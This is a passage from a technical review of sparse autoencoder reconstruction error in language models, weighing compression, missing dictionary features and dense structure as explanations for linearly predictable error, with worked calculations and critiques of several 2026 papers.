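But the algebra gives no comparable result for the size of the error. An error can satisfy the condition on the decoder if it has constant direction and varying size, or constant size and varying direction. No inequality connects the FVU to the R² for the squared norm, so the scores of 70% to 95% for the norm need another explanation.

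Most published scores for the vector are averages over its entries, while the minimum applies to the pooled score. The same argument works for each entry separately. If the decoder is a least-squares fit, the R² for each entry is at least the fraction of that entry's variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. The averaged R² is therefore at least the average of those fractions, which may differ from the FVU. Anyone with the activations and the SAE could compute that average in one pass over the data.

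A real decoder only approximates a least-squares fit on the test data. Training stops before reaching an exact optimum, and the text used for the regression may differ from the SAE's training text. Let $s$ be $E[\mathbf{e}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}]$ divided by the variance of the activations. As long as FVU + $s$ is positive, the minimum becomes

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} \ge \frac{(\text{FVU}+s)^2}{\text{FVU}} .$$

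With an FVU of 0.2, an $s$ of 0.02 raises the minimum from 0.20 to about 0.24, and an $s$ of −0.02 lowers it to about 0.16.

### Shrinkage and the cosine check

A positive $s$ means that the reconstruction is too short, so stretching it would reduce the error. Older SAEs had this problem, called shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the L1 penalty, which those SAEs applied to total latent strength.

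*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when the dictionary directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total strength subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each positive strength, stopping at zero. With $\lambda=1$, strengths of 3 and 1 become 2.5 and 0.5. TopK keeps the full value of each strength it selects.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the L1 penalty also affects the decoder. In an equivalent form of the training problem, the optimal decoder is a ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with an added penalty on large weights. Dorrell's formula implies that $s$ is positive at the optimum, so the errors of L1-trained SAEs should be more linearly predictable than the plain minimum requires, for reasons that have little to do with the language model.

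Engels and colleagues considered whether shrinkage could explain their results. They found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If $\mathbf{B}$ were only reversing a uniform shrinkage, its prediction would point in the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity would be close to 1 (perpendicular vectors have a cosine similarity of 0). They measured a cosine similarity of around 0.5 and concluded that $\mathbf{B}$ does more than reverse a uniform shrinkage.

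The 10% reduction in length is weak evidence of shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show in their paper on gated SAEs that an imperfect reconstruction that no rescaling could improve is still shorter than its input on average, because its mean squared length is the input's minus the error's. An error with 19% of the input's mean squared length makes the reconstruction 10% shorter, because √0.81 = 0.9. Similarly, when TopK turns (3, 1) into (3, 0), the result is 5% shorter, although the latent it kept has exactly the right strength.

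The cosine is more informative. Under the conditions used for the minimum, the cosine calculated from averages over all tokens is

$$\frac{E[\mathbf{e}_{\text{linear}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]}{\sqrt{E\|\mathbf{e}_{\text{linear}}\|^2\;E\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{FVU}}{R^2_{\text{pooled}}}} .$$

If R² equals the FVU, the cosine is 1. A cosine of 0.5 would make R² four times the FVU, so the minimum would account for only a quarter of the linear error. This would count against the simplest version of the deflationary view, in which the regression finds only a scaled-down activation.

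However, these numbers are inconsistent. For the 16,000-latent SAE, R² would have to be four times the FVU of 0.31, or 1.24, but R² can't exceed 1. With an R² of 0.5, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.79. Engels and colleagues don't report the cosine of 0.5 for a particular SAE, and they may have averaged the cosines of individual tokens, which can give a different result.

Centring is another likely reason. The formula subtracts the average from the activations, but Engels and colleagues describe a cosine with the activation itself. As Dorrell notes, an SAE's bias can absorb errors along the average activation, so the linear error contains almost none of that average. Comparing it with an uncentred activation therefore lowers the cosine. If the average vector made up 60% of the activations' mean squared length, the cosine would fall from 0.79 to 0.5, and pure shrinkage towards the average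 would give about 0.63 instead of 1.

The check shows that $\mathbf{B}$ does more than stretch the reconstruction uniformly, but the gap between 0.5 and 1 probably overstates how much more. Repeating the calculation with centred activations, and reporting the FVU and pooled R² for the same SAE, would remove most of the doubt.

### Several causes can produce the same unevenness

Any R² above the minimum reflects uneven reconstruction, but R² doesn't identify the cause. In the example where the SAE loses 90% of the weaker direction, it might have no latent for a feature there. The direction might carry dense activity that a sparse code represents badly. Or the SAE might have all the right latents but usually drop the weak ones to stay within its L0. All three causes give an R² of 0.65 if the losses are the same.

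In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues list several possible contributions to SAE error, including rare features that the dictionary learns poorly, dense structure, latents that never activate, shrinkage, and curved features that need many straight directions to approximate. They caution that the sparse-plus-dense model of Engels and colleagues is a proposed explanation of the error and doesn't identify the sparse and dense parts in a trained model's activations. Similarly, a successful linear prediction shows that the error has structure, but that structure need not correspond to interpretable features.

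A control experiment could measure how much unevenness comes from compression alone. It would involve training an SAE on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, matching its FVU to that of the original SAE, and running the same regression. Such vectors have the same high- and low-variance directions as the activations but no sparse features. If the control were matched to the 16,000-latent SAE, an R² near 0.5 would mean that the deflationary view explains nearly all of the vector result. The other explanations would have to account for the whole excess if R² were near 0.31. Engels and colleagues did not report this control.

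## The view that the dictionary lacks features

If compression alone does not explain all of the measured R², the simplest remaining explanation is that the SAE has too few latents. A language model may use many more features than the SAE has room for, and a feature without a latent would end up in the error. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough when asked, but Anthropic's researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million latents. The model may not have a separate feature for each borough, but the missing latents make it hard to believe that the dictionary is complete.

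Engels and colleagues think absent features make up a large part of the linear error. If so, a wider SAE, or one trained on more suitable text, should remove much of it.

### Three parts of the error

Engels and colleagues start from the weaker version of the linear representation hypothesis. Writing $w_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ on a token and $\mathbf{d}_i$ for its direction, their model of an activation is

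$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \text{Dense}(\mathbf{x}) .$$

The $w_i$ are sparse, as before. The dense component could be random noise, nonlinear features or anything else that does not fit into a few linear dimensions, and the model assumes that a sparse SAE can't learn any of it. (Whether real activations have such a component is a separate question.)

The model also assumes that an SAE with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features. This is a simplification, because training on squared error favors strong features as well as common ones. A feature with strength 10 on one token in 1,000 adds ten times as much to the average squared length as a feature with strength 1 on one token in 100. The argument requires only that the SAE learn some features and miss others.

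The SAE learns its features imperfectly, with directions $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ and strengths $\hat w_i$. Subtracting its reconstruction from the activation gives

$$\mathbf{e} = \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \text{Dense}(\mathbf{x}) + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i - \hat w_i\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}} .$$

Engels and colleagues give the introduced error a sign that conflicts with their definition of SAE error. The slip doesn't change the size of the introduced error, and their experiments compute the SAE error directly, so it doesn't affect their measurements.

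For example, suppose a token has three perpendicular features with strengths 5, 2 and 1, and the SAE has latents for only the first two. It gives the first a strength of 4.5 and drops the second to stay within its L0. The third feature, absent from the dictionary, contributes an error of 1 along its direction. The introduced error is 0.5 along the first direction and 2 along the second. The largest error therefore comes from a feature that is in the dictionary but missing from this reconstruction.

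### Reading absent features off the activation

Absent features are easy to predict if their directions are perpendicular to everything the SAE has learned. Suppose the learned features lie along the first two axes of a three-dimensional space and an absent feature lies along the third. The SAE reconstructs (2, 5, 3) as (2, 5, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0, 3). A linear map that keeps the third entry and sets the others to zero predicts the error exactly for every activation, so the R² is 1 however small the FVU is.

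Engels and colleagues argue that something close to this happens in language models. In their account, the absent features lie in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the learned directions, and the linear map picks out that subspace. If the dense component lies there too, the map also predicts it, and only the introduced error remains unpredicted.

The learned directions can't leave much of the space completely empty, though. An SAE with 16,384 latents has more than four times as many directions as the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, so its directions probably reach every dimension. What matters is how much learned activity there is along an absent feature's direction. Let the absent feature have variance $A$ along that direction and the learned features have variance $L$. If the activity there is unrelated to activity in other directions, a linear map predicts a share

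$$\frac{A}{A+L}$$

of the variance of the absent feature's error. With $A=1$ and $L=1/9$, this is 90%. With $L=1$ it is 50%, and with $L=9$ it is only 10%. The linear map can't tell the absent feature apart from learned features that are active along the same direction.

Training favours high-variance directions, so the features an SAE misses are likely to be concentrated in lower-variance ones, partly separate from the features it learns. Engels and colleagues take the vector scores to mean that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces.

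This account fits the effect of width. A wider SAE has fewer absent features, so a linear map should predict less of its error, and the measured R² does fall. The account fits the effect of L0 less well. Raising L0 at a fixed width adds no latents, but the SAE drops fewer features, which should reduce introduced error. If absent features made up the linear error and introduced error made up the nonlinear error, the linear share should rise with L0. The published trends instead imply that the linear error shrinks faster than the nonlinear error.

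The most likely explanation is that much of the linear error at a low L0 comes from features that the SAE has learned but drops. A defender of the view could reply that SAEs with different L0 values may learn different features because they come from separate training runs. But that would contradict the model's assumption that the number of latents determines which features are absent.

### Why the size of the error would be predictable

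The algebra of lossy reconstruction gives a minimum R² for predicting the error vector but none for predicting its squared norm. The model of absent features, by contrast, explains why a linear probe can predict the norm at all.

Suppose the error is a sum of features with perpendicular directions of length 1. Its squared norm is the sum of the squared strengths:

$$\|\mathbf{e}\|^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 .$$

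A linear probe can only form a weighted sum of the strengths. If it points along $\mathbf{a}=\sum_i b_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, its output is $\sum_i b_i w_i$. The problem is therefore to choose the weights $b_i$ so that $b_i w_i$ stays close to $w_i^2$.

For an on/off feature, which has strength $s_i$ when present and 0 otherwise, the choice $b_i=s_i$ is exact, because $s_i w_i$ equals $w_i^2$ in both cases. With two features of strengths 2 and 3, the probe has weights 2 and 3:

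| Features present | Strengths | Squared norm | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 2, 0 | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Second only | 0, 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Both | 2, 3 | 13 | 4 + 9 = 13 |

When strengths vary, Engels and colleagues choose weights that make the average prediction correct for each feature:

$$b_i = \frac{E[w_i^2]}{E[w_i]} .$$

For an on/off feature this reduces to $s_i$. The formula depends on feature strengths being non-negative. If a feature had strengths $+s$ and $-s$ equally often, as in the mirror-image case from earlier, the denominator would be zero, and no linear probe could predict its squared strength.

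As a harder case, Engels and colleagues consider independent strengths that follow a Poisson distribution, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. For a mean of 1, they print a correlation of 6/√66, or about 0.73, between the probe's output and the squared norm. This is an arithmetic mistake. Their own formula has a numerator of 6 and variances of 11 and 4, so the correlation is

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{11}\,\sqrt{4}} = \frac{6}{\sqrt{44}} \approx 0.90 .$$

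The mistake made their case look weaker than it is. A correlation of 6/√66 gives an R² of about 0.55, which is below the published range for the norm. The corrected correlation gives an R² of about 0.82, near the middle of that range.

A Poisson strength with a mean of 1 is above zero on 63% of tokens, so it isn't sparse. For a rare feature with strength $S$ when active, the same algebra gives an R² close to

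$$\frac{E[S^3]^2}{E[S^2]\,E[S^4]} .$$

This formula is not in the paper. It assumes least-squares weights and many independent, perpendicular features whose strengths have the same kind of distribution.

| Distribution of strength when active | R² for the squared norm |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 |
| Uniform between zero and a maximum | 0.94 |
| Positive half of a normal distribution | 0.85 |
| Exponential | 0.75 |

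The published scores run from 70% to 95%. If the error consisted of rare features missing from the dictionary, the scores would fall in about this range, even if those features' strengths varied a lot.

Real features aren't exactly perpendicular, so Engels and colleagues tested the recipe on vectors whose features they knew. They took the output of a layer 20 Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 62, removed its constant term and fitted a linear probe for its squared norm. The probe's dot product with each latent's direction was approximately equal to that latent's average strength. The derivation gives $E[w^2]/E[w]$ as the weight, which is close to the average strength only if the average is taken over tokens where the latent is active and the strength varies little across those tokens. The result supports the recipe for overlapping SAE directions, but the test didn't use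 the SAE's actual errors.

The derivation would also fit errors that don't come from absent features. Suppose an SAE has a latent for every feature but gives each one 80% of its true strength. The error is then 20% of every feature, and its squared norm is 0.04 times the sum of the squared strengths, which a linear probe predicts equally well. A predictable norm is therefore evidence that the error is a sum of sparse, non-negative features, but it doesn't show that those features lack latents.

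### Tests with known answers

Engels and colleagues tested whether a linear map can separate the parts of an error by constructing activations with known parts. They ran real activations through a layer 20 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and used the outputs, which are sparse sums of known directions, as new activations $\mathbf{x}'$. They then ran $\mathbf{x}'$ through the same SAE and masked some of its latents to imitate features missing from the dictionary. They added Gaussian noise to $\mathbf{x}'$ to imitate a dense component and to the SAE's second output to imitate introduced error.

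They counted whatever the reconstruction and the linear prediction together failed to explain as introduced error. To estimate the dense component, they used the linear error that would remain once the SAE had every feature. They varied the amounts of noise and compared them with the estimates:

| Correlation | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to $\mathbf{x}'$ | 0.98 | 0.14 |
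| Noise added to the SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each estimate closely tracked the kind of noise it was meant to measure and only slightly tracked the other kind. When latents were masked, the reconstruction and the linear prediction together explained about the same share of the variance regardless of how many were missing. So a linear map could recover absent features well in these data.

The correlation for introduced error is weaker evidence than it appears. The noise added to the SAE's output is unrelated to the activation, so no linear map can predict it. Real introduced error includes dropped and weakened features, and a linear map can predict part of it, as the minimum for R² requires. The test therefore assumes that introduced error is linearly unpredictable, which is the assumption that most needs checking. The correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size,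 since estimates that were always half the true amount would have a correlation of 1.

The method failed in the other artificial test, which used 100,000 random directions and produced a parabola, because the masked and unmasked directions occupy the same parts of the space. If the same thing happened on real activations and the masked directions held a tenth of the variance, a linear map would predict only about a tenth of the error. The method would then classify the other 90% as introduced error, even though all the error came from absent features. A low R² therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is complete, and the nonlinear error may contain many absent features.

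It is unclear which test is closer to a real language model. SAE outputs resemble real activations much more than sums of random directions do. But the "absent" features in the successful test were ones the SAE had already learned, which may make them unusually easy to separate. Features that no SAE has found could overlap more with the rest.

### Which features an optimal dictionary can leave out

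In a theoretical paper from June 2026, Dorrell gives some reason to expect absent features to be nearly perpendicular to learned ones. Dorrell asks what must be true of a dictionary if no small change to it would reduce the training loss, which is the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the total strength of the latents.

Consider a feature that remains entirely in the error, with centred strength $\bar s$ (its strength minus its average) and variance $\sigma_s^2$. A nearby latent could start responding to this feature. That would reduce the error but add to the strength penalty. The dictionary can be stable only if, for every latent $d$,

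$$-\cos\theta_d \;\in\; \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_s^2}\,\big[\min\bar s,\ \max\bar s\big]_{\text{latent } d \text{ off}} ,$$

where $\theta_d$ is the angle between the latent's direction and the missing feature's direction. The minimum and maximum are over tokens on which latent $d$ is inactive. A missing feature that varies widely on those tokens gives a wide range and can remain in the error more easily.

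For example, take an on/off feature that has strength $h$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and occurs independently of every latent. The condition becomes

$$-\frac{\lambda}{hp} \;\le\; \cos\theta_d \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{h(1-p)} .$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, $h=5$ and $p=0.01$, the lower limit on the cosine is −10, which excludes nothing, and the upper limit is about 0.1. So this feature can remain in the error only if it is nearly perpendicular to each latent's direction or points away from it. If it overlapped more with some latent, activating that latent whenever the feature appeared would reduce the error by more than it added to the penalty. A weaker feature, with $h=1$, could have a cosine as high as about 0.5. Strong, independent features that an optimal SAE misses should therefore lie in roughly the kind of subspace that Engels and colleagues assume.

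Features that depend on learned ones behave differently. Dorrell gives the example of a dictionary with a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador". The labrador feature is always absent on tokens where the dog latent is inactive, so the allowed range shrinks to a single value. The condition almost never holds, even if the two directions are perpendicular, and the dog latent absorbs part of the labrador direction. Looser relationships keep a missing feature out of the error in only one case. A "yellow" feature that reaches full strength only in "daytime" contexts and is weak elsewhere can't remain in the error if its direction points away from the daytime latent's.

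Under absorption, a missing feature can produce introduced error in the three-part model, and that error can be linear. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0), "labrador" adds (0, 1), and a fifth of dogs are labradors. If the dog latent always has strength 1 on dogs, squared error is lowest when its direction is (1, 0.2). The errors are then (0, 0.8) for labradors and (0, −0.2) for other dogs. The −0.2 is introduced error because it comes from the learned dog feature having the wrong direction. A linear map still predicts both errors exactly, by subtracting 0.2 times the first entry of the activation from the second.

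Many of the features a narrow SAE lacks are probably finer versions of ones it has. For example, wider SAEs often have separate latents for digits and letters in base64 text, where a narrow one has a single latent.

Dorrell also tested SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, on other kinds of text. Code produced clear violations of the condition on missing features. The worst violations involved latents that fire on whitespace in code but on formatting or byte-level information in web text. Indentation carries much more information in code than in web text, and an SAE trained on code could usefully have encoded it.

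In an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a related condition on pairs of learned features held for all 14 million pairs tested on OpenWebText, but failed for some pairs on code and on French and German Wikipedia. So a dictionary can satisfy the theory's conditions on its training text and still lack structure that matters in other text.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary. Dorrell derives them for the strength penalty and an ideal encoder, which can choose the best latent strengths for each token. They may therefore not hold exactly for TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

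### SAEs trained on medical text

If an SAE has a limited number of latents and is trained on broad text, most of its latents should represent features common to many subjects. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether narrower text would help by training SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B had from about 16,000 to about a million latents.

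They report that their SAEs explain 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every L0 they compared. Their SAEs have latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. The examples they list from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 32,000 latents include latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

In the regressions, the medical SAEs had lower R² scores for both the size and the vector of the error. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their SAEs had learned linear features that Gemma Scope left in its error.

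The improvement in explained variance supports this conclusion more than the lower vector score does. A lower FVU also lowers the minimum R², so the score could fall even if nothing about the absent features had changed. The minimum should apply here, because O'Neill and colleagues found that rescaling would hardly improve the reconstructions from either set of SAEs, which means that, apart from the subtraction of averages, the error and reconstruction are nearly uncorrelated. A fairer comparison would subtract the FVU from the pooled R² for each SAE and check whether the difference is also smaller for the medical SAEs.

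The lower score for the norm is harder to dismiss, since the FVU sets no minimum for it. It fits the idea that the medical SAEs leave fewer whole features in the error, but it could also result from the standard layout of the medical examples, which all have a question, options and an answer. Gemma Scope might reconstruct some parts of this layout much worse than others, and a linear probe could easily detect which part a token belongs to.

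The comparison also tests Gemma Scope on text unlike its training data. Dorrell found more violations as the test text became less like the training text, so some of Gemma Scope's disadvantage would be expected on any specialised material. Avoiding that disadvantage is part of the reason to train on one domain, but it means the result doesn't measure how many features Gemma Scope lacks on ordinary text.

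The medical SAEs, however, may have an unfair advantage. They trained on 49 million of the dataset's roughly 50 million tokens, so little similar medical text was left for testing. The widest has about one latent for every 47 training tokens, so it could fit peculiarities of those examples. Training another SAE on 50 million tokens of general text and testing both kinds on new medical text would separate these effects better.

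O'Neill and colleagues also contradict themselves about the nonlinear error. They report a higher nonlinear FVU for their SAEs, but say that most of the leftover error is in a smaller nonlinear remainder. If both sets of SAEs reconstruct the same activations, a higher nonlinear FVU means a larger nonlinear error. The total error can still be smaller if the linear error fell by more than the nonlinear error rose.

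The minimum R² limits how far this can go. Since R² is at least the FVU,

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \le \text{FVU}\times(1-\text{FVU}) .$$

In an invented example, a Gemma Scope SAE with an FVU of 0.30 and an R² of 0.55 has a nonlinear FVU of 0.135. If a medical SAE has an FVU of 0.20, its nonlinear FVU can be at most 0.16, so an increase is possible. If its FVU is 0.15, the limit is about 0.13, so the nonlinear FVU must fall. Whether the reported increase is plausible therefore depends on the exact values. O'Neill and colleagues may have meant the nonlinear *share* of the error, which would be higher in a smaller and "more purely nonlinear" error. That reading removes the contradiction, but it isn't how they define nonlinear FVU.

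If the nonlinear error really did grow, medical training replaced some linear error with a smaller amount of error that a linear map can't predict, rather than only removing the error caused by absent features. One possible reason is that a more specialised dictionary contains more similar directions, which make it harder for the encoder to choose the right latents and strengths.

### Training more SAEs on the residual

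A more direct way to look for missing features is to train another SAE on the error. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, do this repeatedly, using a method called boosting. The first SAE reconstructs the activation, and each later SAE reconstructs the error that remains after the ones before it. The final reconstruction is the sum of their outputs. This sum has the same form as the output of a single SAE with all their latents, but each encoder after the first takes the remaining error as its input.

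They trained eight SAEs in this way for each of three language models. For comparison, they trained one wide SAE with the same total number of latents and aimed for the same total L0. The models were GELU-1L, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The scores are the shares of variance explained on new text, averaged over the entries of the activation:

| Model | First SAE alone | One wide SAE | Eight boosted SAEs |
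|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 87.5% | 94.6% | 96.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 90.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.5% |

In Gemma 2 2B, boosting reduced the unexplained share from 8% to 0.5%. Sparse sums of learned directions can therefore reconstruct nearly all of the original error, given enough latents and a high enough total L0. The later latents also seem to have some meaning. Gadgil and colleagues had language models score how well short descriptions predict when each latent fires, and the boosted set for Gemma scored 0.814, compared with 0.803 for the first SAE. From examples, they judge that the last SAEs tend to learn more specific features than the first.

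These results are what one would expect if the first dictionary lacked many features, but boosting can also recover features that the first SAE already had. In the earlier example with eight activations, TopK with $k=1$ reconstructs (3, 1) as (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1). A second SAE with the same four directions supplies the dropped latent and reconstructs (0, 1) perfectly, so boosting removes all the error without adding a new direction. Boosting can also correct wrong feature strengths. The SAEs for GELU-1L are of an older type prone to shrinkage, so a later SAE may simply restore some of the missing strength.

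The comparison with the wide SAE supports the same conclusion. The wide SAE had as many latents as the boosted set and a comparable L0, yet for Gemma it left about ten times as much variance unexplained, so a shortage of latents can't explain the difference. Either the wide SAE trained badly, or working on the residual in stages makes it easier to choose the right latents.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the error, but separately on its linear and nonlinear parts, to compare the two. Boosting works on the whole error, so it doesn't show which part each new SAE removes. Rerunning the regression after every round would show this. Comparing the later SAEs' directions with those in the first dictionary would also help. Close copies would suggest that boosting mostly recovers dropped or weakened features. Many new directions, along with a rapid fall in the linear error, would be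 good evidence that the first dictionary lacked features.

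## The view that activations hold dense structure

Boosting removed most of the error by increasing both the total number of latents and the number active per token, so it doesn't show which increase mattered. A third interpretation of the regressions attributes the predictable error to the limit on active latents. Part of the activation may vary on nearly every token, as the distance from the start of a sentence does. An SAE with a small L0 must then either use some of its few active latents on this part every time or leave it out. A linear map has no such limit, so it can copy this part directly.

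The effect of L0 fits this view better than it fits the view that the autoencoder is missing features. A higher L0 gives the autoencoder room to represent directions that are always active, so the linearly predictable part of the error should fall quickly as L0 rises, and the published trends imply that it does.

### What a dense subspace costs a sparse code

Suppose the activation has three entries. The first is +1 or −1, equally often. One of the other two is 2 and the other is 0. An SAE has latents along (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the latent with the largest score. The SAE reconstructs (−1, 2, 0) as (0, 2, 0), which leaves an error of (−1, 0, 0). A linear map that copies the first entry and sets the others to zero predicts the error exactly on every token.

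If the first entry is +3 or −3 instead, the SAE keeps it and turns (−3, 2, 0) into (−3, 0, 0). The error is (0, 2, 0), which a linear map also predicts exactly. The dense direction causes all of this error, although the error has no component along it. In both cases the R² is 1 even though the SAE has a latent for everything.

A dense subspace of rank $r$ has $r$ perpendicular directions, all active on most tokens. A linear map needs $r$ directions to copy it. Latent strengths can't be negative, so the natural sparse code has a pair of opposite latents for each direction, or $2r$ in total, with $r$ active on every token. At a rank of 24 and an L0 of 60, that leaves 36 active latents for everything else.

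The SAE could save active latents by covering the subspace with many directions and using only the nearest one. For a plane in which every direction is equally common, the costs are:

| Code | Active latents per token | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 evenly spaced latents | 1 | 18% |
| 8 evenly spaced latents | 1 | 5% |
| 16 evenly spaced latents | 1 | 1.3% |
| 4 latents in two opposite pairs | 2 | 0% |

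This works in a plane, but the number of latents needed grows exponentially with the rank. With only one active latent, limiting the loss to 10% everywhere in a 24-dimensional subspace would take at least 600 billion latents.

The JumpReLU penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent also favors rare features over weak dense ones. With $\lambda=1$, representing a direction that is always at +0.7 or −0.7 adds 1 per token to the penalty and reduces squared error by only 0.49. Representing a feature with strength 2 on one token in 1,000 adds an average of 0.001 per token to the penalty and reduces squared error by 0.004. Training should therefore keep the rare feature and leave out the dense direction, even though leaving out the dense direction adds over 100 times as much error. Adding more latents wouldn't change this calculation.

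### Low-rank and high-dimensional structure

"Dense" has two meanings in this literature. The dense component that Engels and colleagues define doesn't fit in a low-dimensional subspace. But in their conclusion they suggest "incorporating low-rank dense side channels" into SAEs, and a low-rank channel can carry only what lies in such a subspace. A component with 24 directions falls outside their definition, and an SAE could learn it with 24 pairs of latents.

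The two kinds of dense structure have different effects on the regression. If an SAE leaves out a low-rank component, the linear error lies mostly in a few directions. A linear map can predict this error almost perfectly, as long as the SAE's learned features are not very active in those directions.

High-dimensional structure, such as noise in every direction, is harder to separate from the rest of the activation. Suppose the SAE reconstructs everything except independent noise, which makes up a tenth of the variance in each direction. The linear map then predicts only a tenth of the error, which is the minimum R² for an FVU of 0.1. If the noise instead has the same absolute size in each direction, it makes up a larger share of the variance in low-variance directions, so R² is higher. With total variances of 4 and 1 and noise variance of 0.65 in each direction, R² is 0.41. The optimal code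 for Gaussian data gave the same R² earlier, so the regression can't distinguish this kind of noise from ordinary lossy compression.

The linear map also misses much of the noise, which then counts as nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the dense component may contribute to their estimate of nonlinear error. Their artificial test used Gaussian noise, so it is more informative about high-dimensional structure than about low-rank structure.

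A simple calculation would show which kind matters more. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the linear error along its principal components, which are the perpendicular directions that capture as much of its variance as possible, in order. The best linear channel of rank $r$ added to a fixed SAE removes this share of the linear error:

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d} .$$

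A small side channel would be enough if the first 24 components contained nearly all the variance, but one of that size would hardly help if the variance were spread over thousands of components. Engels and colleagues report the total R² but not how the variance is distributed across components, which could be computed without further training.

The scores for the error norm provide some indirect evidence. A Gaussian error is symmetric, so a linear probe on that error can't predict its squared norm at all. If the error has equal variance in $r$ directions, its squared norm has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/r}$ times its average. That is 29% of the average for 24 directions and 2.4% for all 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B.

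High-dimensional noise adds a nearly constant amount to the squared norm, so it barely reduces the probe's R². Low-rank noise adds a lot of variation that the probe can't predict. The published R² scores of 70% to 95% are therefore evidence against symmetric low-rank variation as the main source of error. They are weaker evidence against dense directions with lopsided values, which are small on most tokens and large and positive on some.

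### A linear bottleneck beside the SAE

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026), tested the low-rank idea by adding a linear bottleneck in parallel with an SAE. In its simplest form, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \text{Sae}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}\mathbf{x} .$$

The matrix $\mathbf{V}$ reduces the activation to $r$ numbers, and $\mathbf{U}$ turns them back into a vector. The rank has to be small, because a full-rank channel could copy the whole activation and make the SAE unnecessary.

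A transcoder doesn't have this problem. It predicts a sublayer's output from its input, which Shi and colleagues describe as extending sparse reconstruction from activations to a sublayer's computation. Even a full-rank linear skip connection from input to output can carry only the linear part of that computation, so the latents still have to account for the rest. A gain from a skip connection would therefore show that part of the computation is linear, not that the activation has a low-rank dense part.

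Deng and colleagues used BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines BatchTopK as keeping the $Bk$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens get more than $k$ active latents and others fewer. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, and each smaller dictionary must also reconstruct the activation by itself.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the two main layers in the original regressions, a rank-24 bottleneck reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. It also improved both types of SAE on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a property of the text, and on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a few latents affects one property without disturbing others.

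These comparisons were at matched sparsity. If that means the same number of active latents, the version with the bottleneck has 24 extra numbers per token. A stricter comparison would give it 24 fewer active latents.

The part of the activation that the bottleneck absorbed consisted mostly of the top principal components and a few entries with unusually large values. Deng and colleagues then removed it and compared the damage with that from other removals:

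| What they removed | Next-token cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| The absorbed component | 7.5 times as high |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 times as high |
| The 787 sparse latents best aligned with the component | 2.9 times as high |

The absorbed component also contained information about the text's topic. Removing it reduced topic classification accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 98.7% to chance. Removing 2,048 topic-related sparse latents hardly changed the accuracy, which suggests that an ordinary dictionary encodes this information redundantly across many latents.

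The factor of 7.5 is harder to interpret than the topic result. Guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens gives a cross-entropy of about 12.5 nats (natural-logarithm units). If the model normally scores 2 nats, 7.5 times that is 15, which is worse than guessing, so removing the component must make the model confidently wrong. This may be because the altered activation is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The top 24 principal components cover nearly the same subspace, but removing them does much less damage, so the size of the effect depends on fine details of the removal.

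None of these measurements shows how much linear error the bottleneck removes. It must remove some if the original SAE had linear error along the directions in $\mathbf{U}$. At a minimum of the squared error, the derivative with respect to $\mathbf{V}$ is zero, which gives

$$\mathbf{U}^{\mathsf{T}} E[\mathbf{e}\,\mathbf{x}^{\mathsf{T}}] = 0 .$$

This assumes the SAE still receives the original activation as its input. The remaining error along those 24 directions is then uncorrelated with every entry of the activation, so a linear map can't predict any of it. It is unknown how much linearly predictable error those directions had before. The direct test is to train SAEs with and without the bottleneck at the same L0, and report the FVU and pooled R² of each.

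### Removing the largest direction

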